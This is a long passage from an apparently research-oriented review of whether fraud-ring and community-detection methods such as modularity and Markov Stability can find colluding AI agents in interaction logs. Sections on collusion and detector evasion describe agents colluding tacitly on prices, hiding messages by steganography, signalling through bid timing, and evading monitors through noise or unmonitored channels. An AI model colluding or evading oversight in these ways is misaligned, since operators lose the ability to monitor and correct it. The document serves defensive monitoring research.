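# Can methods for finding fraud rings in payment networks find colluding AI agents?

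## Fraud rings, colluding agents and the records they leave

A fraud ring is a group of people or accounts that commit fraud in coordination. Each payment can pass for an ordinary purchase or transfer and is hard to catch on its own, so investigators also turn payment records into networks and search the networks for groups. AI agents now pose a similar problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model inside software that loops through planning a step, acting through tools and observing the outcome. Organisations run such agents in teams, where they message one another and work on shared files, and some members may end up working together toward something the operator never approved.

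It is an open question whether methods that find fraud rings can also find colluding AI agents. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which a fraud-ring detector searches records of AI agents for groups at several scales. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of payment data, logs of agents acting in public, and laboratory experiments.

### Rings and laundering networks

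Investigators find some rings by starting with one or two suspicious people. *Suspicious Activity Reports Document Transactions of International Fraud Ring*, from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, describes a ring that used stolen account details to take money and wire it abroad. A bank alerted federal agents to two people, and investigators then used other bank records to find more participants. Other rings can be found through what their members share. According to *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), card-fraud rings reuse one device across many cards in short bursts, and a single transaction from such a ring can appear normal when a model scores each transaction separately.

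A money laundering network is a set of accounts through which criminals pass illegal money to hide where it came from. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. Placement brings the money into the financial system, layering moves and mixes it, and integration spends it on purchases that look legitimate. Card thieves try to take as much money as possible quickly, whereas launderers process a steady stream over long periods, so their activity becomes visible only across many transactions. Investigators look for recurring shapes: many accounts paying into one (fan-in), one account paying out to many (fan-out), or money that travels through several accounts and returns to its start (a cycle).

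### From a record to a network

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a payment network, each account is a node, and an edge joins each pair of accounts that have exchanged money. Suppose account A pays B £200 three times, B pays C £150 twice, C pays A £300 once, and D pays a landlord, E, £900 once. The analyst must choose how to weight the edges. Counting payments gives A–B a weight of 3, B–C 2, and C–A and D–E 1 each, so A–B is the strongest tie. Adding up pounds gives 600, 300, 300 and 900, so the strongest tie is D–E, a rent payment. Keeping the direction of each payment preserves the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Without direction, the same three accounts form a triangle, which three friends splitting bills would also produce.

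For agents the raw material is an interaction log, the time-stamped record of what each agent sent, did or touched. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, recommend that platforms record messages with their times and routing, actions such as bids and calls to outside software, and every read or write to shared memory. A very small log might run like this:

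| Time | Agent | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | P | edit | page 1 |
| 10:04 | Q | edit | page 1 |
| 10:07 | R | edit | page 1 |
| 10:30 | P | message | agent Q |
| 11:00 | P | edit | page 2 |
| 11:03 | Q | edit | page 2 |
| 12:00 | R | tool call | price database |
| 18:00 | S | tool call | price database |

The direct network uses only the messages and has one edge, from P to Q. Every other entry in the log connects an agent to an object. A projection turns these entries into ties between agents by linking any two that acted on the same object and weighting the link by the number of objects they share. P and Q share two pages, so their link has weight 2, while P–R, Q–R and R–S each have weight 1. The weights are the off-diagonal entries of *BBᵀ*, where *B* has a row for each agent and a column for each object, with a 1 where the agent acted on the object and 0 elsewhere.

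The tie between R and S is dubious because their queries are six hours apart, and a time window removes it. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) builds a network from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. It records a "coordination episode" when at least a set number of distinct agents act on one post or comment within a set number of minutes. Two agents get an edge if they took part in the same episode, weighted by the number of episodes they shared. Fraud investigators have linked accounts by what they have in common for years. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) links two Google Play accounts if they review similar sets of apps. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) treats accounts that share phones or internet addresses as parts of one connected component, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, either directly or through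 other nodes.

Projection, which links any two agents that edited the same page, can make unrelated agents look connected. A page with 100 editors produces 4,950 linked pairs, though the agents may have nothing in common except that they edited a popular page. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, encountered this problem in the edit history of a small German wiki that thousands of agents had turned into a message board. The front page alone dominated the network statistics until Murtuza left it out of the analyses it distorted.

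A worse error in the same work concerned the null model, which describes what the data would look like without the effect being tested. Murtuza paired edits made to the same page within a time window, counted the pairs with two different authors, and compared that count with the counts after randomly shuffling the agents' names. The code had already discarded every pair by a single author, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs had different authors and no shuffle could give a higher count. The first run gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination, but the test would have given a significant result on any data. Murtuza noticed the error only because the observed count was identical to the total. When the pairs were rebuilt without regard to authorship, the result pointed the other way, toward single agents editing in bursts.

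### What counts as collusion

Collusion among AI agents is coordination by some of them toward an end that the system's operator did not intend and that harms the shared task or third parties. The colluding agents form a coalition. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, start from an older definition that requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a shared benefit at someone else's expense. They object to any test that depends on what the agents gain, because language models may not have consistent preferences. Instead, they let an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful, and ask whether the agents communicated and then took those actions. Their coalitions have at least two members. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, also allow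 a coalition of one, which makes sense for a monitor that inspects each agent but not for a search for groups, since a lone saboteur has no partner to be linked to.

The distinction that matters most for network methods is the one competition law draws between explicit and tacit collusion. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) defines collusion as explicit when an agreement sustains it, and tacit when competitors coordinate without communicating, by recognising that their interests depend on one another. Reid and colleagues give an example with AI sellers. Several businesses on an online marketplace each deploy an agent to set prices and tell it to maximise profit. Each agent observes that rivals match a price cut, which leaves everyone with thinner margins, and often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level without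 the agents sending each other any messages.

In simulations reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents instructed to value future profits highly colluded tacitly. Two such sellers raised prices by 22%, while five raised them by only 3%.

A network of messages would show nothing in these markets. The analyst would have to build the network from actions instead, for instance by linking sellers whose prices move together, but prices also move together when sellers have the same costs. The method is better suited to explicit collusion and to collusion hidden by steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent text. Steganography defeats a monitor that reads the text, but a network of who wrote to whom, when and how often does not depend on the wording, so the edge between the agents remains as long as the carrier message is in the log. If agents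 signal through the timing or size of a bid instead, there may be no message edge to find.

### Tight groups are not guilty groups

Density is the share of possible ties in a group that actually exist. A community is a group whose nodes have stronger ties to one another than a stated comparison model predicts. Both describe association, which is not evidence of wrongdoing.

*Network Analysis of Global Banking Systems and Detection of Suspicious Transactions* (2025) analyses the Dutch bank Rabobank's payment network of 1,624,030 accounts. Ordinary customers in the network fall into small groups, or communities, that transact more among themselves than with outsiders, as families and businesses with regular suppliers would. The paper's method uses these communities only to divide the network into searchable pieces, then searches each piece for payments that are suspicious because they are small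 and run in cycles.

Honest agents also cluster for ordinary reasons. A planning agent and the three coding agents it directs exchange messages all day because their work requires it. Mukherjee and colleagues say the synchronised activity they detect "is not inherently malicious", since fan communities produce it too, and they warn that their labels are weak indications that nobody has checked case by case. Idowu and colleagues add that agents with shared training data or similar architectures may act alike without any coordination because they react to the same situation in the same way, a problem that is greater for AI than for people.

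Thresholds need care for the same reason. The app-review study set its density cut-off at 0.5 because the least dense of 23 groups controlled by known fraudsters was just above that value. A cut-off chosen this way catches the known fraudsters, but researchers still need to measure how many honest groups also exceed it.

### Alarm, names and harm

"Detecting collusion" can mean concluding that some coalition exists, identifying its members, or showing that they did harm.

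Deciding whether any coalition exists means testing the hypothesis that nobody colludes against the hypothesis that some unknown group does. Rose and colleagues point out that a monitor can do this without knowing which group it is. Identifying the members is harder, if only because there are so many possible groups. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more, which is 1,013 for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. A method that divides the whole network into communities always returns groups, even when everyone is honest, so it can suggest possible colluders but can't establish that anyone is colluding.

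Showing that agents caused harm takes evidence beyond the pattern of ties between them. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures harm as the team's loss compared with honest cooperation. It found agents that planned in their messages to collude but then often chose innocent actions. A network of messages would link those agents as strongly as if they had carried out the plan. Studies therefore have to state whether they count every attempt to collude or only the successful ones. They also have to state, as Mohsin and Rahman stress, whether the monitor decides before or after the outcome is known.

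### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of guilty cases that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both. The false-alarm rate also depends on who counts as innocent. Mohsin and Rahman include agents who coordinate privately for honest purposes and agents who are told to collude but refuse. A detector that rarely flags idle bystanders may still flag many of these agents.

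AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The adjusted Rand index compares two partitions, usually the groups a method found and the true ones. It goes through every pair of nodes and counts those that both partitions put together, then corrects for chance:

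adjusted Rand index = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

Suppose six agents form two true groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and a method returns {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. The true groups contain 6 of the 15 possible pairs, the returned groups contain 7, and 4 pairs appear in both. The expected overlap by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs, and the adjusted Rand index uses the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5, as the maximum. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), so misplacing one agent out of six lowers the score from 1 to about 0.32. In a large network, a method can split up a small coalition and still score well, because big groups contain nearly all the pairs. A partition of a thousand agents can score close to 1 even if it separates all three members of a coalition.

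None of these measures gives the chance that an alarm is right, which depends on how rare collusion is. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 colludes, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 agents there are 100 colluders, of whom it flags 90. There are also 99,900 honest agents, of whom it flags 999. Of its 1,089 alarms, 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, with a share *π* of colluders, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct alarms (the precision) is

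precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

This detector is decent by the usual standards. Its AUROC would be about 0.945 even if it ranked cases at random within the flagged and unflagged groups. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the precision to about 47%, so results at very low false-alarm rates are more useful than a high AUROC.

Precision depends just as much on whether the detector flags accounts or transactions. Project Hertha, a 2025 experiment with the Bank of England on simulated payments, assumed that 1% of accounts but only 0.04% of transactions were criminal. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, these rates were based on expert input and existing statistics. At these rates, the same hypothetical detector would be right in about 48% of its account alarms but only about 3.5% of its transaction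 alarms. No comparable estimate exists for AI agents, so any precision figure for them depends on a guess about *π*.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a monitor checks an honest team every hour, and each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. Rose and colleagues describe sequential tests that keep the error rate low over a whole run, but they detect collusion more slowly.

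### The question of transfer

Fraud-ring methods can find colluding agents only if the colluders leave ties in the log that stand out from honest teamwork, as a ring's shared devices and circular payments stand out from ordinary commerce. A coalition may have two members or hundreds, and nobody knows the size beforehand. This makes methods such as Markov Stability attractive, because it uses random walks to find groups at several scales. However, a group that persists across scales could just as well be an honest one, such as a department.

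The other condition concerns how the monitored parties respond. Deprez and colleagues note that criminals keep changing tactics, so patterns from past cases become less useful and models trained on them can get worse over time. Idowu and colleagues expect that agents could also adapt if they come to associate certain patterns with penalties. They could add noise to their actions, rotate their schemes or move to channels the monitor does not cover, especially if they can read their own logs. Mukherjee and colleagues assume an adversary who lacks full knowledge of the detector but can see which posts survive, and who changes the timing, targets and group size accordingly. The network's edges and weights are calculated from those same quantities.

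## How random walks reveal groups at several scales

Most methods for finding communities score the possible partitions of a network and search for the highest-scoring one. Modularity, the standard score, uses only the direct ties between nodes, and the groups it favours depend on the size of the whole network. Markov Stability instead uses random walks of adjustable length, and longer walks reveal larger groups.

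### Modularity and its resolution limit

The modularity of a partition is the share of edge weight inside its groups, minus the share that would fall there by chance:

*Q* = Σ [ *w*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ], summed over the groups

Here *m* is the total weight of the network's edges, and *w* is the weight of the edges inside one group. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and *d* is the sum of the degrees of the group's members. The squared term, (*d*/2*m*)², is the probability that a random edge would have both ends in the group if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the loose ends at random. It is squared because each end has probability *d*/2*m* of belonging to the group.

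The edges between accounts A to E in the earlier example can be weighted by number of payments: A–B 3, B–C 2, C–A 1 and D–E 1, for a total weight of 7. The three accounts that pass money in a circle, {A, B, C}, add 6/7 − (12/14)², or 0.122, to the score. The tenant and the landlord, {D, E}, add exactly the same amount, 1/7 − (2/14)².

Merging two groups raises modularity when the weight between them is more than *d*₁*d*₂/2*m*, the weight expected by chance. As the rest of the network grows, *m* grows and the expected weight shrinks. In a large enough network, a single stray payment between two small groups exceeds the expected weight, so the partition with the highest modularity merges them.

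*Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) demonstrated the effect with a ring of 30 cliques, which are groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Each clique had five nodes, and a single edge joined it to each of its neighbours on the ring. The obvious partition into 30 cliques has a modularity of 0.876, but merging them in pairs raises it to 0.888. The merging rule also favours joining neighbouring cliques. Each clique has a total degree of 22 and the network has 330 edges, so the chance level is 22 × 22 / 660, or about 0.73, which is less than the one edge between neighbours.

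This is the resolution limit. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculated that modularity can miss groups with fewer than about √(*m*/2) internal edges, even when the groups are barely connected to each other. When groups have many edges to outsiders, the limit can rise to *m*/4. In a payment network with a million unweighted edges, √(*m*/2) is about 707, and 38 accounts that all deal with one another have only 703 edges among them. Modularity could merge two such rings into a single group if one payment links them. In an agent log with 10,000 edges, the same could happen to two coalitions of 12 agents. An analyst can look for the missed groups by searching again inside each group that modularity returns.

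A high modularity score is also poor evidence that a network has groups at all. Suppose 100 accounts form a closed ring in which each pays the next. Cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten accounts gives a modularity of 90/100 − 10 × (1/10)², or 0.8, even though every part of the ring is alike. Fortunato and Barthélemy report a rule of thumb that a modularity above 0.3 or 0.4 indicates real groups. They also warn that random networks can score very high, so a modularity value is informative only when compared with the value for a random network of the same size.

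### Following the ties for longer

An example with eight accounts shows how the random walk changes the result. The accounts form four pairs, and the pairs form two groups of four accounts. Every two accounts share an edge, which has weight 10 if they are in the same pair, 1 if they are in different pairs of the same group, and 0.1 if they are in different groups. Each account has a degree of 10 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 12.4.

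A random walker jumps from account to account, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. From any account, it jumps to that account's partner with probability 10/12.4, or about 81%, to the other pair in the same four with probability 16%, and to the other four with probability 3%. It will probably stay in its pair for the first few jumps and in its four for a good while longer. After a very long time, its position no longer depends on where it started.

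Delvenne, Yaliraki and Barahona (2008), in *Stability of graph communities across time scales*, turned this idea into a score. For each group, they take the probability that the walker is in the group at the start and again at time *t*, and subtract the probability that two unrelated walkers are both in it. Adding up the differences over all groups gives the Markov Stability of the partition. In the notation of Lambiotte, Delvenne and Barahona (2015), in *Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks*, the version in continuous time is

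*r*(*t*, *H*) = trace *H*ᵀ [ Π exp(−*t*(*I* − *D*⁻¹*A*)) − πᵀπ ] *H*

| Symbol | Meaning | For the eight accounts |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Matrix of edge weights | 10, 1 or 0.1 for each pair of accounts |
| *D* | Diagonal matrix of the degrees | 12.4 in every diagonal place |
| *D*⁻¹*A* | Probabilities of each single jump | 0.81 to the partner |
| *I* | Identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere | 8 × 8 |
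| *t* | Markov time, the average number of jumps | The analyst varies it |
| π | Row vector of the long-run probability of being at each node, its degree divided by 2*m* | 1/8 for each account |
| Π | Diagonal matrix with the same probabilities | 1/8 in every diagonal place |
| πᵀπ | Probabilities that two unrelated walkers are at any two given nodes | 1/64 in every place |
| *H* | The partition, with a row for each node, a column for each group, and a 1 where the node belongs to the group | 8 × 4 for the pairs, 8 × 2 for the fours |

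The formula uses an exponential because the walker jumps at random moments, once per unit of time on average. By time *t* it may have made any number of jumps, including none, and exp(−*t*(*I* − *D*⁻¹*A*)) averages over these possibilities. Multiplying by Π makes the walker start at each node with that node's long-run probability. *H*ᵀ and *H* then add up the entries by group, which leaves a matrix with one row and one column for each group. The diagonal entries concern walkers that end in the group where they began, and the trace is the sum of those entries.

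Modularity is the case where the walker makes exactly one jump. *D*⁻¹*A* then replaces the exponential, and since Π is *D*/2*m*, the product Π*D*⁻¹*A* is *A*/2*m*. Summing this within each group gives *w*/*m*, and summing πᵀπ gives (*d*/2*m*)², so the trace is the modularity formula. The continuous version at *t* = 1 gives slightly different numbers because the walker makes one jump only on average and has a 37% chance of making none.

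At *t* = 0 the walker hasn't moved, and the best partition puts every node in its own group. After a long time, the best partition typically has two groups. The score is a sum of terms that fade at different rates, and each term belongs to a pattern of positive and negative values over the nodes (an eigenvector of *D*⁻¹*A*). Eventually only the slowest-fading pattern matters. Delvenne and colleagues show that putting two nodes in the same group then raises the score only if their values in this pattern have the same sign, so the positive nodes form one group and the negative nodes form the other. This is the two-way spectral split, which analysts had used as a rule of thumb for decades. Researchers have since applied it repeatedly to divide AI agents into ever smaller groups.

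### The eight accounts, worked through

The eight accounts have three such patterns besides the constant one. In the slowest, one four is positive and the other negative. A single jump multiplies it by (10 + 2 − 0.4)/12.4, or 0.9355, so in continuous time it fades as *a* = exp(−0.0645*t*). A pattern that sets one pair against the other pair in the same four shrinks by (10 − 2)/12.4 at each jump and fades as *b* = exp(−0.355*t*). A pattern that sets one account against its partner fades fastest, as *c* = exp(−1.81*t*), because the walker changes sides at most jumps. In these terms the three natural partitions score

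single accounts: 0.125*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*c*

pairs: 0.25*a* + 0.5*b*

fours: 0.5*a*

| Markov time | Single accounts | Pairs | Fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.783** | 0.731 | 0.497 |
| 1 | 0.375 | **0.585** | 0.469 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.266 | **0.362** |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.069 | **0.138** |

Single accounts score highest until *t* is about 0.19. The pairs then score highest until *b* falls to half of *a*, at *t* = ln 2 / 0.290, or about 2.39, and the fours score highest from then on. All the scores shrink as *t* grows, so it makes sense to compare scores only between partitions at the same Markov time.

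Maximising modularity gives only one of these answers, the pairs. The edges inside the pairs have a total weight of 40 out of 49.6, so the pairs score 40/49.6 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.556. The fours contain 48 of the 49.6 and score 48/49.6 − 2 × (1/2)² = 0.468. If two rings of four accounts each had committed the fraud, an analyst who maximised modularity would report four rings of two. Lambiotte and colleagues built a similar network with 16 nodes, and as Markov time increased, the best partition went from 16 groups to 8, then 4, then 2.

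The full formula becomes expensive for large networks, because after the exponential nearly every node has some probability of reaching every other and the computer has to store all those numbers. Lambiotte and colleagues put the practical limit at around 20,000 nodes. For networks of more than 100,000 nodes they recommend a linear approximation:

*r*(*t*, *H*) ≈ (1 − Σ(*d*/2*m*)²) − *t* × (share of edge weight between groups)

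At *t* = 1 this is exactly modularity. For the eight accounts, the pairs score 0.75 − 0.194*t* and the fours score 0.5 − 0.032*t*, so the fours overtake the pairs at *t* = 1.55, instead of 2.39 with the full formula. Beyond *t* = 15.5 the approximation puts all eight accounts in one group, which the full formula never does. Rabobank's network of 1.6 million accounts is far too large for the full formula, so a bank of that size would have to use the approximation or split the network into pieces first.

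### Which walk to follow

The choice of random walk affects which groups appear. Because the ordinary walker spends time at each node in proportion to its degree, the ordinary score favours groups with similar total degree, which tends to put very active nodes in different groups. A variant in which the walker leaves active nodes sooner favours groups with similar numbers of nodes instead. Lambiotte and colleagues compared the two on the 297-neuron network of a small worm, where both gave three main groups. The ordinary version divided the 20 most connected neurons 13, 5 and 2 among the groups, and the variant divided them 18, 2 and 0. In a log of AI agents, the ordinary version may therefore separate two busy agents even if they coordinate closely.

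Payments and messages also have a direction, so Lambiotte and colleagues use a walker that follows edges only forwards. Because it could get stuck at an account that receives money but never sends any, they let it occasionally jump to a random node, usually with probability 0.15. In a directed network, the best groups are those in which the walker stays for a long time. A circle of payments keeps the walker moving among its members, but if three friends each pay a shop, it soon moves from them to the shop. An analyst looking for laundering cycles would therefore do better to keep the directions.

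### Long chains and the field-of-view limit

Modularity can also split up nodes that belong together. Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues (2011), in *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection*, built a network of five 20-node rings, with strong edges around each ring and weak edges between rings. Maximising modularity gave 8 groups. Infomap, which looks for the shortest description of a walker's path, gave 18. Markov Stability gave the correct 5 from a Markov time of about 2 onwards, and this was the only partition that persisted. With two rings of 50 nodes, modularity gave 10 groups.

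Schaub and colleagues call this the field-of-view limit. A single jump reaches only a node's immediate neighbours, so a method that considers only single jumps works well for groups in which everyone deals with everyone, but it cannot recognise that the two ends of a long chain belong together. In another test, five groups of 200 nodes each had mostly local ties, plus a varying number of random shortcuts. With few shortcuts, modularity found 27 groups and Infomap found 87. Modularity found five only when there were enough shortcuts to bring any two nodes in a group within about seven steps of each other. Markov Stability found five groups throughout, at shorter Markov times when there were more shortcuts.

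The layering stage of money laundering produces chains like these, and so would a group of agents that pass an instruction from one to the next. Under the merging rule, modularity splits a chain of *n* accounts with single edges in the middle when *n*² is greater than 2*m*, so the length at which chains split grows with the network. In a network with a million edges, a chain must have more than 1,414 accounts to split, and few launderers would need one that long. In a log with 200 edges, a chain of only 21 agents splits. For an analyst using modularity, the bigger concern is therefore merged rings in bank data and broken chains in a small agent log.

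A longer Markov time rejoins chains that a shorter time splits, but it can also merge small groups that a shorter time keeps separate. In the linear approximation, two groups merge when *t* times the weight between them exceeds *d*₁*d*₂/2*m*. For example, if a log with 10,000 edges contains two cliques of 12 agents each, with one edge between them and one from each to the rest of the log, the cliques stay separate only if *t* is below about 0.90. A chain of 200 agents in the same log stays whole only if *t* is above 2, so no single value of *t* keeps the cliques separate and the chain whole.

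Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, found the same for a score equivalent to this approximation. Changing the parameter moves the resolution limit without removing it, and no single setting seems to find every group when group sizes vary widely. Schaub and colleagues concede that even with the full formula, very uneven groups may not all appear at one Markov time. A search for coalitions should therefore collect candidate groups from every Markov time scanned, even when the rest of the partition looks wrong.

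### Choosing scales

A scan over Markov time returns a partition at every step, and the analyst must decide which partitions reflect real structure. According to *The stability of a graph partition* (2013), a relevant partition should persist over a comparatively long range of Markov times and survive small changes to the network and the optimisation.

Finding the best partition exactly is impractical for all but small networks, so analysts use fast approximate methods such as the Louvain algorithm. It moves nodes between groups as long as the score improves, then repeats the process with whole groups. The partition it reaches depends on its random starting point. If a hundred runs reach nearly the same partition, the network probably has a clear best partition at that Markov time, but if they reach many different ones, it probably doesn't.

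Analysts compare two partitions using the normalised variation of information. It measures how much information you still need to identify a node's group in one partition once you know its group in the other, adds the amounts for both directions, and divides by the logarithm of the number of nodes. Identical partitions score 0. For the eight accounts, an account's pair determines its group of four, but its group of four leaves two possible pairs, so one bit is missing. The base-2 logarithm of eight is three, so the distance between the pairs and the fours is 1/3.

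*PyGenStability* (Arnaudon, Schindler and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automates the procedure. By default it tries 20 Markov times, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to about 3.2, and runs the optimisation 100 times at each. It measures how much the partitions from different runs vary at each Markov time, and how much the best partitions at different times differ. It then looks for stretches of Markov time over which the best partition hardly changes, and within each stretch selects the time at which the runs produce the most similar partitions. In a test network of 270 nodes with groups planted at three scales, the software recovered the 27 small, 9 medium and 3 large groups.

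The default range of times can hide large groups. In the eight-account network, single accounts are the best grouping at ten of the 20 default times, pairs at nine, and groups of four only at the last. The groups of four would therefore appear as a single point at the end of the scan, not a plateau, and the analyst would have to extend the range to see that they persist.

However, a long plateau at two groups is weak evidence, because long walks typically lead to a two-way split. Almost any connected network will show such a plateau if the scan goes on long enough. In a network of 379 researchers who had written papers together, Delvenne and colleagues therefore treated the two-way split as trivially long-lived and highlighted a partition into five groups, which also persisted. The partition that maximised modularity had 21 groups and was best for only a short time.

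Real data can be less clear. *Semantic Communities and Boundary-Spanning Lyrics in K-pop* (2026) scanned a network of song lyrics at 13 Markov times between 0.1 and 100, with ten optimisation runs at each. The only robust plateau had two groups and lay towards the coarse end. For a finer view, the study selected a partition into 24 groups and compared it with 20 partitions from the Louvain algorithm. The adjusted Rand index averaged 0.55, so the methods agreed on the rough outline but not the exact boundaries. If the nodes were suspected agents, many would change groups depending on the method.

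Disagreement between runs can be useful. Schaub and colleagues found that the groups in Switzerland's part of the European power grid kept switching between neighbouring groups as Markov time increased. The Swiss grid is a hub that carries about 11% of Europe's electricity, so it has strong ties on several sides. An account or agent that keeps changing groups may likewise be a go-between.

In *Robust Markov stability for community detection at a scale learned based on the structure*, Aref and Mathiyarasan (2025) tried to choose one scale automatically. They generated 10,000 artificial networks with known groups and found the Markov time that best recovered the groups in each. They then trained a model to predict this time from 11 features of a network, such as its number of edges and average degree. On 500 new artificial networks, their method did significantly better than 25 of 29 other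 algorithms.

The method would be hard to use unchanged on payments or agent logs. Aref and Mathiyarasan tested it only on networks without weights or directions. Without weights, every account in the eight-account network is tied equally to every other, so the groups disappear. The method also requires a connected network, so their software adds edges between any disconnected parts, but a ring that deals only with itself is easiest to find as a separate part. Because the model was trained to match whole partitions, it will tend to choose a scale that suits most of the network, which may be the wrong one for a small coalition.

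### Structure and intent

A more basic check is to compare the network with a randomised copy. Lambiotte and colleagues did this with the matches played by 115 American college football teams, which belong to 12 divisions. The real network had a long plateau at 12 groups. The plateau disappeared when they rewired the matches at random while keeping each team's number of matches, so the 12 groups did not come from the method or from some teams playing more often than others.

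Stability across scales is evidence of structure but not of intent. The football divisions, for example, are innocent. Rewiring tests only whether the ties are random. If the eight accounts belonged to four married couples in two families, they would have the same scores, plateaus and crossing points as if they belonged to four pairs of criminals in two gangs who moved the same amounts, because the formula doesn't take into account what the payments were for.

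Markov Stability compares the walker with random mixing, and any working organisation will easily show more group structure than that, even if no one is colluding. An analyst looking for collusion would want to compare a suspect log with logs of honest agents doing the same work, and look for groups that persist only in the suspect log. The result would still depend on the method. *Generalized Markov stability of network communities* (Patelli, Gabrielli and Cimini, 2019) points out that there is no universal definition of a community, and that different random walks on the same network produce different communities.

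### Groups too faint or too small to find

Some groups leave too little trace for any of these methods. Researchers study this with the stochastic block model, which assigns nodes to groups and then links each pair of nodes at random, with a higher probability if they share a group. Consider *n* nodes in two equal groups, and let *a* and *b* now stand for link rates: two nodes in the same group have a link with probability *a*/*n*, and two nodes in different groups with probability *b*/*n*. When *n* is large, it is possible to do better than guessing only if

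(*a* − *b*)² > 2(*a* + *b*)

Physicists conjectured this threshold, and mathematicians then proved it for two groups (Peel and Schaub 2020, *Detectability of hierarchical communities in networks*). With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, each node has on average four links inside its group and one outside. The left side is 36 and the right side is 20, so the groups are detectable. With *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, each node has on average 3.5 links inside and 1.5 outside. The left side falls to 16 and the right side is still 20, so no method can do better than guessing, even though members of a group have more than twice as many links to each other as to outsiders. Passing the test guarantees only that some method will beat guessing, and that method may still put many nodes in the wrong group.

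A longer log can make the groups detectable. If doubling the collection time doubles both link rates, *a* = 14 and *b* = 6 give 64 against 40, which is enough. In this example, raising both rates by just over 25% would also be enough. This assumes that the new links are independent of the old ones, which isn't true if the same agents repeat the same exchanges.

Finding a large group doesn't guarantee that its subgroups can be found. Peel and Schaub simulated networks of 16,384 nodes with two large groups, each divided into two smaller ones. They made the large groups steadily easier to find while keeping the signal for the small ones at the detectability threshold. Recovery of the large groups became perfect, but recovery of the small groups levelled off at the score expected from splitting each large group at random. A method that finds a stable department in an agent log may therefore miss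 a coalition inside it. Detecting the coalition depends on the contrast among links within the department.

A method can also miss a small group by assigning its members to larger ones. *Detectability of minority communities in networks* (Li and Peel, 2026) simulated networks of 6,000 nodes with an average of five links each, divided into two large groups and one smaller one. When the smaller group had 17% of the nodes, or 1,020 members, a standard spectral method found the two large groups and split the small group's members about evenly between them. When the smaller group had 32%, nearly an equal share, the method separated it correctly. Networks with several small groups also had an intermediate stage, in which the method separated the small groups from the large ones but merged them with each other.

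The small groups can be told apart only if their members have, on average, noticeably more links to their own group than to an equally large set of outsiders. In Li and Peel's formula, the difference must exceed roughly the square root of the average number of links per node, which is about 2.2 when nodes have five links each. Part of the difficulty comes from the spectral method. Belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly update estimates of each other's group, did as well or better in their simulations.

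These results are for sparse networks, in which most pairs of nodes have no direct link. In a dense network, even a clique, a group whose members are all linked to each other, can be hard to find. The standard problem links each pair of *n* nodes with probability one half, then picks some nodes and makes them a clique. Known efficient methods can find this planted clique only if it has at least about √*n* members, or roughly 100 in a network of 10,000. An exhaustive search could pick out a clique of around 30, but there are too many combinations to check in practice. Even unlimited computing power couldn't pick out a coalition of five, because a network this dense contains huge numbers of five-member cliques by chance. If many agents in a log touch the same popular pages, linking every two agents that share a page can produce a network almost as dense.

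Tiny groups are much easier to find in a sparse network if all their members deal with one another. A random network of 10,000 nodes with five links each contains only about 21 triangles and almost certainly no clique of four. An analyst could therefore find a planted clique of four by listing the cliques, without a community method. Real logs contain many honest cliques of four, though, because agents that work with the same colleague often work with each other too.

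## What studies of bank and payment data show

Banks and payment companies search their transaction networks for groups, but nobody appears to have published a study that applies Markov Stability to payment records. Most published systems run the Louvain algorithm, or its improved version, Leiden, at a single resolution. Others connect accounts that share details such as a phone number, look for dense clusters of similar accounts, or trace money from one payment to the next. Only the density method takes into account whether a group persists across scales.

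In most of these systems, analysts use the groups only to decide where to look. They become suspicious because of what they find there, such as money that returns to the account it started from or leaves an account soon after it arrives.

### Dividing the network and searching the pieces

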